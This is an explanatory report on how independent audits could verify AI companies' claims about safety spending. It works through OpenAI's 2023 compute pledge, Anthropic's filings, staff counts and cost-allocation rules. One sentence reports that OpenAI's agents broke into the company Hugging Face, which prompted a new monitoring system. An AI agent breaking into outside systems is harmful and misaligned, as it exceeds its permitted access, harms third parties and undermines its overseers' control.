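# Independent audits of what AI companies spend on safety, and what makes them believable to the public

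## What it means to audit safety spending

Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that companies building the most capable AI models devote to finding out whether those models are dangerous and making them less so. Companies sometimes make public claims about this spending, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In an audit of safety spending, someone outside the company examines such a claim and reports the result to the people deciding whether to believe it.

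Suppose a company announces that it devoted 12% of its compute to safety last year. Compute is the computing capacity a developer uses to train, test and run its models, and it is often the largest cost. Outsiders mostly couldn't check the claim, because the records that could settle it, such as logs of which jobs ran on which chips, stay inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, says that many of these companies invest substantially in safety, but that the details are largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. It adds that publishing more probably would not fix this, since much of the detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Other industries have dealt with the same difficulty by letting an auditor see the confidential records and publish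 a conclusion about them.

### The parties, and what they would count

Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. An auditor gathers evidence about a claim that someone else is responsible for, then reports a conclusion that should raise other people's confidence in the claim. International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) sets out the rules for doing this outside ordinary financial accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the standard and national bodies reissue it, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did with *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

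Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. Here, the responsible party is the AI developer, which did the spending and usually also calculated the figure. The practitioner tests the figure. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, including legislators, investors, the company's staff and the general public. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes users as typically the recipients of the responsible party's services, assets or information. That description is a little narrow for AI, because people who have never used a chatbot may still bear the risk if the safety work is missing. Such a large and scattered group cannot easily hire an auditor, and in practice the responsible party often does the hiring itself, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025). This arrangement, known as the company-pays model, gives readers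 an obvious reason for suspicion.

Some work that a company might call an audit does not fit this structure. A consultant's assessment of whether the company is ready for an audit usually would not fit, because nobody outside the company uses it. Internal audit is harder to classify. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a department inside each developer that would report directly to the board. The department could be a real check on managers, but the public would learn only what the board chose to release.

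An auditor could measure safety spending in money, compute or staff. Money includes salaries, contractors, grants and cloud bills, all recorded in the company's ledger. Compute is a quantity of chip time, which engineers record in scheduling systems that were not designed for accounting. Staff can be counted by heads or hours. These measures can give different results, because a developer could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety and give them a fiftieth of its chips. Most public claims express safety spending as a share of some total, so a company can raise that share by choosing a smaller total as well as by spending more.

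### Criteria

The criteria are the written rules for calculating a figure such as "12%" from what the company actually did with its chips. For a safety share, they would have to specify which projects count as safety, which total to use as the denominator, and how to divide joint costs, which serve both safety and product performance.

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can accept criteria only if they have five qualities. They must be relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough to include everything that would change those decisions, reliable enough that different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results, neutral, and understandable. The users must also be able to read the criteria. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If a developer defined safety spending as "work that helps AI benefit humanity" and refused to make the definition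 more precise, the auditor would have to decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law required it.

When suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject matter, ISAE 3000 allows an engagement on that part alone, with a warning in the report that it does not cover the rest. An auditor could then report on, say, the payroll of a named safety team. The company might select only the parts that make it look good, so practitioners should consider whether it is leaving out larger and less flattering activities. The IAASB gives the example of a mining company that reports its alignment with a set of United Nations goals but omits the one on life below water, while its production may be contaminating water. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it reported growth in its safety team but omitted a cut in that team's compute.

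Who writes the criteria also matters. Auditors presume criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows an open process, and are relevant to what the report's users need to know. People still dispute what counts as AI safety spending, so a developer commissioning an audit today would probably write its own criteria. ISAE 3000 permits this as long as the result does not mislead users. Under the standard, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if users helped choose the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define criteria themselves instead of only validating a company's chosen approach.

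### How sure the auditor is

Auditors test samples, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, so they do not offer certainty. They offer two levels of assurance, as well as a separate service that provides no assurance.

Reasonable assurance is the higher level, roughly comparable to the audit of a company's annual accounts. The practitioner has to understand the internal controls behind the figure, assess where it could be materially wrong, and revise the plan when evidence conflicts with that assessment. The conclusion is a positive opinion, which for safety spending might read: "In our opinion, the company's statement that it devoted 12% of its compute to safety in 2026 is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the published criteria."

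Limited assurance involves less work than reasonable assurance and leaves a greater risk that the auditor has missed something. The auditor needs to go beyond the planned tests only if they turn up something suspicious, and must then investigate until the matter is resolved. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the 12% figure is materially misstated." According to the IAASB, limited assurance can range from just above a level that is clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with identically worded conclusions could therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and a reader would have to study the description of procedures to tell them apart.

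Under ISAE 3000, if a subject is unfit for reasonable assurance because no one can identify it or measure it consistently, it is also unfit for limited assurance. A company therefore cannot make up for a vague definition of safety by choosing the cheaper limited assurance report.

Agreed-upon procedures are the service that provides no assurance. The practitioner and the client agree on a list of tests, then the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion on what they add up to. A finding might read, "We traced 40 computing jobs labelled 'safety' to their project approvals; 37 matched and three had no approval on file." The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, sets the rules. It lists the eligibility of expenditures claimed from a funding programme as one suitable use, which is fairly close to safety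 spending.

This format has some merit while the definition of safety spending is in dispute. Findings must be objectively verifiable, meaning that another practitioner running the same tests would get equivalent results, and nobody has to pretend that the definition is settled. However, the client has agreed to the tests, and the practitioner's report must state that it makes no representation about whether they were appropriate. The international ethics code for accountants doesn't require the practitioner to be independent for this work, though a contract or national law may. Readers also have to draw their own conclusions, which a regulator can do but most members of the public can't. A practitioner who sees that the client has picked the tests to bias readers should refuse the work, but nobody outside would see which tests were left out.

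### Which standard would apply

An auditor checking compute and staff time would use ISAE 3000, or ISRS 4400 if they are not giving an opinion. A schedule of safety costs drawn from the ledger is historical financial information, so an auditor could treat it as a single element of the accounts under the IAASB's *ISA 805 (Revised), Special Considerations* (2016). An auditor who does not also audit the company's full accounts may find this impracticable because they know too little about its controls and record-keeping. This tends to favour the firm that the company already pays to audit its accounts.

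A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers sustainability information and takes effect for reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, with early use permitted. It replaces ISAE 3000 for that purpose only, and the IAASB staff's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) explains an exception for countries that have not yet adopted the new standard. A company cannot declare any subject it likes to be sustainability, but the category does include social and governance matters, such as customer health and safety. A safety share in a sustainability report might therefore come under ISSA 5000, while the same figure in a blog post would more likely stay under ISAE 3000. Both standards offer the same two levels of assurance. However, ISSA 5000 covers only engagements where someone other than the auditor has done the measuring, while practitioners can adapt ISAE 3000 to engagements where the auditor does it.

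Many of the leading developers are American, and the United States has its own rules. The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, updated in September 2026, lists American adoption of ISSA 5000 as still in progress, with practitioners using the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, lists three types of attestation engagement: the examination, which gives reasonable assurance; the review; and agreed-upon procedures. An American "attestation report" on safety spending could therefore contain no opinion, so readers would need to check which type of engagement it describes.

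Auditing compute would also need engineers. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate an outside expert's competence and ask about interests that could threaten the expert's objectivity. For AI, these would presumably include shares in the developer or a recent job there. The IAASB (2026) has made narrow changes to the rules on using such experts in both ISAE 3000 and ISRS 4400.

### Spent, spent on safety, or made safer

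People who ask about safety spending may want to know whether the company spent what it says, whether the money went to safety, or whether the spending made anything safer.

Suppose the invented company used 100 million chip-hours last year and labelled 12 million of them "safety". Suppose it used 5 million of those to train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which made the model both less dangerous and easier to sell. An auditor with access to the logs can confirm that the company used the 12 million hours and that the total was 100 million. This is ordinary audit work, even if it is laborious.

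Whether the company spent the money on safety depends on the criteria for what counts as safety spending. The safety share is 12% if the criteria include all of the shared training, 9.5% if they include half, and 7% if they include none. The company could report any of these figures without falsifying records, and an auditor could give a clean opinion (one without reservations) on each, provided the criteria were suitable and published. With good criteria, an audit can establish whether the money went to safety, but with poor ones, a clean opinion may mean only that the company followed its own labels.

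A spending audit cannot show whether anything became safer. The 12 million hours might have gone on research that failed, or a clever idea might have achieved more with a tenth of the chips. Finding out requires examining the models and their safeguards, and outside organisations already do some of this. Gomez and colleagues cite external tests of particular models for dangerous capabilities and for deception.

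One reason to audit inputs such as spending and compute is that companies make promises about them, and a promise about last year's compute is easier to check than a claim about the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. A cut in safety work could also show up in spending before it leads to any harm. But a company that earns praise for spending a high share on safety has a motive to relabel ordinary work as safety work. I think this is more a reason for strict criteria than a reason against auditing, but it does limit how much people can rely on the number.

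### Being believed and deserving belief

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a report. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the report deserves that belief, given the evidence the auditor saw, the criteria, and the auditor's freedom to report bad news. A report can have either quality without the other. A famous firm's report might convince many people even if the spending it covers is badly defined, while a thorough report from a small, unknown technical group might convince almost no one.

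The accounting profession's ethics code makes a similar distinction, requiring independence both of mind and in appearance. Brundage and colleagues refer to both when they write of "justified confidence" and "well-calibrated trust". An audit of safety spending has to deserve belief and also be believed. If people believe an audit that doesn't deserve it, they stop asking questions and are worse off than with no audit. A sound audit that the public doesn't believe may still help a board or a regulator, but it doesn't help the member of the public who wanted to know about the 12%.

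Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Their proposal would give auditors access to a wide range of information, including records of compute allocation, but any audit done soon would still depend to some extent on the company's honesty.

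A search up to 4 December 2026 found no published independent audit of any AI developer's safety spending. The direct evidence is limited to companies' statements about their spending and outside reviews of other parts of their work. Cost accounting and the economic theory of auditing help clarify what an audit report could establish. Field experiments, archival studies and case histories from other industries provide evidence on whether auditors find and report the truth under different arrangements. Experiments on readers and opinion surveys provide evidence on whether the public would believe the auditors.

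## What AI companies have said they spend, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the best-documented claim an AI company has made about its safety spending. OpenAI published a percentage, but more than three years later people still disagree about what it promised.

### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new research team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), describes the compute promised for this work in two ways. In the opening summary, OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving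 superintelligence alignment, and adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

The words "to date" limit the total to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They don't specify how much of that the safety work would get each year. "Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that a company has contracted for but that haven't been installed yet. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". That wording seems to include compute that OpenAI had not yet acquired, and some readers did take the pledge to mean a fifth of everything the company would have over the four years.

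A hypothetical example shows how far apart the readings are. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured at the start could do 100 units of work in a year, and the company grew so quickly that its yearly totals were 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the four years | Units in all | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's starting compute, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
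| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the starting compute, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of each year's actual compute | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety forty times as much as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the most generous reading, though it is probably the one a casual reader remembers. Even a fifth of the starting compute every year would come to less than 1% of what the company used in the fourth year. A pledge tied to a past total becomes a smaller share of the company's compute each year the company grows.

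### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Days later, Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but that executives routinely turned down the team's requests.

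One source said that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. So the team, like outsiders, didn't know how much compute to expect.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Their accounts mostly agree, although one source said the shortage had been there from the start, while others said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is fairly good evidence about how much compute the Superalignment team received, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI as a whole, because people close to one team of about 25 would not necessarily know how much compute other teams were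 using for related work.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but it explained its position in an August 2024 letter to a group of US senators. The senators had asked whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, a wording that again leaves out the date that fixed the total. OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just a specific team, and that the company continued to uphold it. Altman said the same in public.

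OpenAI is right that the pledge never promised all the compute to one team, since the announcement said many teams would contribute. But "AI safety" covers much more than superintelligence alignment. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If all of that counts towards the 20%, the company could meet the pledge partly with work it would have done anyway. The letter also replaced "four years" with a period with no stated end.

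*Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a 2026 New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, put the share that the team received at 1–2%. The profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. In the invented example, 1–2% of the first year's compute is one or two units. That is well below the five units the team would get if OpenAI spread the smallest version of the pledge evenly, and far below 20. But it fits a schedule that leaves most of the compute to the last year. The four years run until July 2027, so on that schedule OpenAI hasn't yet broken its promise, regardless of what happened to the team.

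Altman told the New Yorker that some people want a leader who picks a view and never changes it, while his field changes extremely quickly. That may be a reasonable defence of changing a research plan, but it is less convincing for a numerical commitment, because a company that changes its mind can announce a new number and say what happened to the old one.

An auditor could have settled much of this, because quarterly budgets, flex requests and refusals presumably all leave records. There may be more of these records now, since The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". But OpenAI would first have had to commit to one row of the table above and say whose work counted.

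### OpenAI's compute figures from 2026

OpenAI and its executives gave several more figures in 2026. In February The Irish Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that the company was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this and said that long-term, foundational research still took up the majority of its compute and investment. Even if that is accurate, it is very weak evidence of spending on safety, because Chen linked the research to OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher, and a lot of foundational research makes models more capable.

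In August OpenAI announced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. The 2023 pledge used the same percentage by coincidence. If monitoring covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add about 2% to the total. This may be one of the easier kinds of safety spending to audit, because a monitor presumably runs as an identifiable job alongside the work it checks.

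OpenAI has also published data on how its chip allocation changed when it restricted a model for safety reasons. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company confined the model to higher-security environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, absorbing about 85% of the chips that Astra-class models had lost. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the analysed workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

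So when a company restricts a model, it can move the freed chips straight to other models. Nobody should count those chips as safety compute without checking where they went. OpenAI could say how its allocation changed in a single week, to a tenth of a percentage point, so at least some of the records an auditor would need exist. Those records break chips down by model, and an audit of safety spending would also need a breakdown by purpose.

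In September 2026 Chen said that 5–10% of OpenAI's compute had moved to safety. This figure is more useful than "the majority" of compute for foundational research, because it is recent and about safety, but it still needs a good deal of explanation. If safety work was already using 3 units of compute out of 100, moving another 5 to 10 would bring it to between 8 and 13. From the same starting point, safety would end up with only 5.5 to 8 units if the percentage refers to research compute alone and research takes half of the total. The upper end of Chen's range is also twice the lower end, and for a company of OpenAI's size the difference is a great deal of money.

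It also matters what the compute was moved to. Monitoring that adds 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, and covers between a quarter and a little over half of the company's other work, would by itself take 5–10% of all compute. A company could reach Chen's figure with more monitoring and no more research on how to control future systems, or with research and no additional monitoring. Both might be worthwhile, but they protect against different things.

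Chen's figure also bears on the old pledge. September 2026 falls in the pledge's fourth year, when the invented company uses 2,700 units. If 5% of that went to work that counts under the pledge, safety would get 135 units a year. Even if the company had delivered nothing before, it would deliver the 20 units required by the smallest reading in under two months, and the 80 required by the larger one in about seven. OpenAI's real growth may have been slower or faster than this. But on the narrower readings, OpenAI could well honour its pledge in full before July 2027, long after it disbanded the team at the centre of the announcement.

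Some safety measures cost a company a lot but use little compute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training, holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring stronger evidence of safe behaviour before a model advances to the next stage. The main cost of a delay is the revenue a company doesn't earn, which a ledger doesn't record, so a spending audit would miss it. A pause can even raise the safety share without any additional safety work, because a company that stops a large training run and leaves the chips idle uses less compute in total.

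### Money: the call for one third, and Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The research it described included ways of overseeing AI systems and keeping them honest, making them reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Including "ethical use" makes the category wider still. A version published in the journal Science in 2024 estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The share of money spent on safety could be far from the share of papers, especially as companies don't publish everything they do.

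The one-third target and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different things, so one third isn't necessarily much more ambitious. If a company spends 60 units on research and 40 on serving customers, a third of its research budget is 20 units, or 20% of its total spending. The one-third proposal didn't include a rule for sorting a budget into safety and the rest, and a call to action didn't need one. A company that wanted to claim it had met the target would need such a rule, particularly for costs shared between safety and other work.

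Outsiders might look for spending figures in a company's published accounts. Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document companies submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The Commission's rules require an independent audit of the annual financial statements in an S-1, but let companies present figures for part of a year unaudited. Headcounts and management's commentary are not part of the audited statements.

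Zvi Mowshowitz went through the document in his newsletter, thezvi, and quotes the Wall Street Journal's reporting on it. Anthropic had $4.6 billion of revenue and spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, a year that the rules require an auditor to cover. An auditor would have covered the computing figure if it appears in the financial statements, but not if it appears only in the commentary. Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and recorded a net loss of more than $80 billion for the half-year. Those are interim figures, as are the $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments it held on 30 June.

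Most of that loss, about $72 billion, came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments rather than from running the company. These charges grew as Anthropic's valuation rose. Dividing safety spending by all the costs in those accounts would give a tiny and fairly meaningless share. Anyone preparing an audited safety share would have to exclude such charges from the total and say so.

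The S-1 also shows how much the size of a pledge could depend on the meaning of "secured", the word OpenAI used in 2023. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and thezvi puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic pledged 20% of the compute it had secured, that would be about $1.5 billion based on what it spent on computing in 2025, or $90 billion based on the cloud agreements.

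Accounts like these are unlikely to show safety spending separately. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not to divide it by purpose, so safety research can be reported on the same line as research that makes models more capable. Other safety costs, such as monitoring customers' use, could appear on a different line. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the S-1 is a figure for safety spending, though he thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. As a listed company, Anthropic will now publish audited accounts every year. These will give outsiders a reliable figure to compare safety spending with, but someone will still need to supply and check the safety figure itself.

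### Counting people

Staff are easier to count from outside than chips or money, because people describe their jobs in public. In March 2026 the research firm Glass.ai estimated that AI companies had 373 safety staff among more than 11,000, or about 3%. The companies objected to the estimate. Outsiders have to infer what people do from evidence such as job titles and profiles, so they will miss an engineer who spends half the week on safety but has an ordinary title. They could also count people with "safety" in their title who mostly moderate content. The first error seems more likely to matter in companies where safety work is spread across many teams. A company that thinks an estimate is too low could publish its own count and its definition of safety staff, which would give outsiders something firmer to test.

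The companies' own numbers tend to be less precise. In November 2025, CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* reported that Anthropic had some 60 research teams trying to identify threats and build safeguards. The figure suggests great effort, but nobody could use it to calculate the share of spending that goes to safety, because a team might have three members or thirty, and these teams also study how customers use the company's models.

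Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in an essay of 30 November 2026. According to Barkha Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, most of them from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says these were also technical employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

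Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the S-1, so the 100 people who moved are just under 2% of the staff. They are a larger share of the technical staff, and if they include some of the company's best engineers, losing them could set back other projects more than their number suggests. Their contribution also depends on how long they stay. If they all returned to their old jobs after six weeks, they would have done about 12 person-years of work, compared with 100 if they stayed for a year.

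Some safety work is also commercially useful. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal its models and underlying technology, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals is safety work on almost any definition, but a company would want to protect its trade secrets even if its models were harmless.

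Shareholders now have a stake in whether statements like Amodei's are accurate. Anthropic made its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Investors can sue a listed company if they rely on a materially false statement it makes. That gives Anthropic some reason to be careful, but the threat of a lawsuit works best against clear falsehoods. An investor would have a hard time proving that a statement about a transfer to "safety projects" was false when the company decides which projects those are.

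### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, also made grants in 2026. These are a different organisation's spending on work outside the company, so OpenAI shouldn't count them as its own safety spending, even when the recipients work on AI safety. The grants don't show how much of OpenAI's compute or staff time goes to making its models safe. Outsiders may be able to check the grants better than anything in the company's own budget, because American charities have to file public tax returns that list their larger grants to domestic organisations, and the recipients can confirm what they received.

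### The claims compared

The table lists each claim with the total it is based on. The last column shows what someone without access to the company's records could establish.

| Quantity | Total it is a share of | Period | Source | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute, for superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 | OpenAI | The wording only |
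| At least 20% of compute, for safety across the company | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" | OpenAI's letter to senators, August 2024 | The wording, and how it differs from 2023 |
| Nothing close to 20% of compute, for one team | Compute secured by July 2023 | July 2023 to May 2024 | Kahn | Whether other former staff agree |
| 1–2% of compute, for the same team | OpenAI's compute | The team's lifetime | The New Yorker, 2026 | Whether other former staff agree |
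| "Majority" of compute and investment, for long-term research | OpenAI's compute and investment | As of February 2026 | Chen, in The Irish Times | Nothing; not a safety figure |
| About 20% extra compute, for monitoring | The work that the monitoring covers | From August 2026 | OpenAI, in The Next Web | Nothing without usage records |
| 5–10% of compute moved to safety | OpenAI's compute, or part of it | As of September 2026 | Chen | Nothing without allocation records |
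| At least one third of budgets (a target) | AI research and development budgets | Ongoing | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Total research expense of listed companies, but not the safety part |
| 373 safety staff | More than 11,000 staff | March 2026 | Glass.ai | Much of the count, from public job information |
| Some 60 research teams | None given | November 2025 | CBS News | Little, without a list of teams |
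| More than 100 staff moved, after dozens earlier | None given; about 5,300 employees in all | From November 2026 | Amodei, in Mathur | Some moves, if staff update their public profiles |
| $7.3 billion spent on computing; no safety share | Not a share | 2025 | Anthropic's S-1, through thezvi | The total, as far as the audited accounts cover it |
| Grants to outside organisations | Not a share of company spending | 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Larger grants, from tax returns and recipients |

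## How safety spending would be counted and tested

Even an auditor with full access to a company's records couldn't check most of these claims, because the companies haven't published rules for what counts as safety work. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, is easy to classify because it is safety work on most definitions and a company can't sell much of it directly. Other work, such as security, serves both safety and sales. Abuse monitoring catches people who want help writing malware and spammers who cost the company money. The training in refusals and instruction-following from the earlier chip-hours example is part of post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

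### One budget, six safety shares

Suppose a company has a $10 billion research budget, which funds all the work in the table below. Each row adds another kind of work to the company's definition of safety.

| Work added to the definition | Cost ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 150 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 100 | 250 | 2.5% |
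| Safeguards against misuse | 250 | 500 | 5% |
| Security | 300 | 800 | 8% |
| Half of joint post-training | 750 | 1,550 | 15.5% |
| The other half | 750 | 2,300 | 23% |

The company does the same work in every row. As in the chip-hours example, an auditor could give each of these shares a clean opinion under its own criteria. The company could advertise 23% while a critic put the figure at 2.5%, and both calculations would be correct.

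Joint post-training accounts for 15 of the 23 percentage points, so the rule for dividing it affects the result more than all the other choices combined. The percentage also depends on which spending the total includes. If the company spends another $15 billion on running its products, including that amount lowers the safety share from 23% to 9.2%.

### How other fields classify awkward costs

Statisticians, government buyers and tax inspectors have had to classify spending by purpose, often when the people reporting it had a reason to distort the figures.

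Many countries compile their research statistics using the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. To count as research and development, work has to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The manual sorts borderline activities into those to include, exclude or split. For example, it includes creating new security techniques but excludes using standard ones. It also excludes routine tests, even if researchers carry them out.

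An AI company couldn't simply copy this boundary. Running the same dangerous-capability tests on every new model may be routine, but it is how the company finds out that a model is dangerous. The list of awkward cases settled in advance would be more useful to copy.

The OECD has two rules for joint costs. It counts a pilot plant entirely as research when research is its main purpose, even if the company sells the plant's output. For very expensive projects that also provide an ordinary service, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers, it counts only the extra cost of the experimental part. The second rule seems fairer for post-training, where an all-or-nothing judgement about the main purpose would move the invented company's safety share by 15 points.

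Companies often classify their own work when they answer research surveys, and a clear definition is the main protection against misclassification. The OECD lets statisticians treat most projects at a research institute as research, but wants them to check projects in ordinary businesses against the five criteria. A safety team is part of a business, so an auditor shouldn't count a project as safety work just because that team runs it.

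The American rules for costing government contracts, *Part 9904—Cost Accounting Standards*, guard against contractors charging the government twice for the same cost, once directly and again through overheads. A contractor classifies its own costs but must have a written policy and apply it consistently. An engineering department that normally treats typing as an overhead can't assign a few typists to one project and charge their time to it directly. An AI company might be tempted to do something similar with the engineers who maintain its computing clusters, charging their time directly to safety projects but treating it as an overhead everywhere else.

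Under these standards, a contractor has to divide joint costs in reasonable proportion to how much each purpose caused them or benefited from them. In one illustration, the manager of one contract books a flight on a company aircraft, and the manager of a second contract hears about it and comes along. The company has to divide the cost of the flight between the two contracts. Under an additional-cost rule like the OECD's, the second contract would be charged almost nothing, because the plane was flying anyway. Both answers are defensible, so an AI company could pick whichever gave the better number unless someone set the rule beforehand.

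Tax inspectors have the most experience with companies that have a reason to exaggerate. The United States gives companies a tax credit for increasing their research, so they can save money by relabelling ordinary work as research. Two Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guides, the *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) and the *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)* (2008), explain how IRS staff should test claims for the credit. Some of the tax law may have changed since, but the methods suit safety spending rather well.

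The IRS wants companies to connect each cost to a particular research activity. A common failure is to multiply a whole department's wages by a percentage that a manager remembers or guesses. Some of these managers hadn't worked in the area during the years in question. In *Eustace v. Commissioner*, a company with a staff of 450 listed the salaries of 227 employees its tax manager thought qualified. Six employees testified about their work. The court rejected the claim and refused to estimate a reasonable share itself.

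Tax law also allocates some joint costs by a flat percentage. According to Lewis Rice's *New Regulations Clarify the Term "Internal Use Software"*, a law firm's summary, a company may count 25% of its qualifying research spending on certain software that serves both its own staff and outsiders. To qualify, the company must expect dealings with outsiders to make up at least 10% of the software's use. A flat percentage is arbitrary, but it is easy to apply and leaves the company little to dispute.

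Suppose the invented company's post-training would have cost $1,200 million without the safety part, and a third of the training examples concern safety. The table shows how much of the actual $1,500 million cost would count as safety spending under different rules, added to the $800 million of other safety work.

| Rule for joint post-training | Amount counted ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
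| Main purpose, judged to be sales | 0 | 8% |
| Additional cost of the safety part | 300 | 11% |
| A flat 25% | 375 | 11.75% |
| Share of training examples | 500 | 13% |
| Equal split between the two purposes | 750 | 15.5% |
| Main purpose, judged to be safety | 1,500 | 23% |

The additional-cost rule comes closest to measuring what most people probably want to know, which is how much more the company spent because it cared about safety. Its weakness is that someone, usually a company employee, has to estimate what post-training would have cost without the safety work. An auditor could compare the estimate with earlier budgets, contracts for safety training data, and the cost of test runs that left out the safety data. A count of training examples is easier to check but also easier to manipulate, since a company could add thousands of very short ones.

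### Fixing the rules and matching the accounts

An audit of safety spending should begin before the year it covers. The company would publish its criteria, including the joint-cost rule, the total that safety spending will be divided by, and a list of worked examples. Otherwise it could wait for the results and choose the definition that makes them look best. OpenAI's 20% pledge would fail at this stage. The version on its safety page in May 2026 still didn't define how to measure compute or over what period, according to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry in a commercial tracker of company policies.

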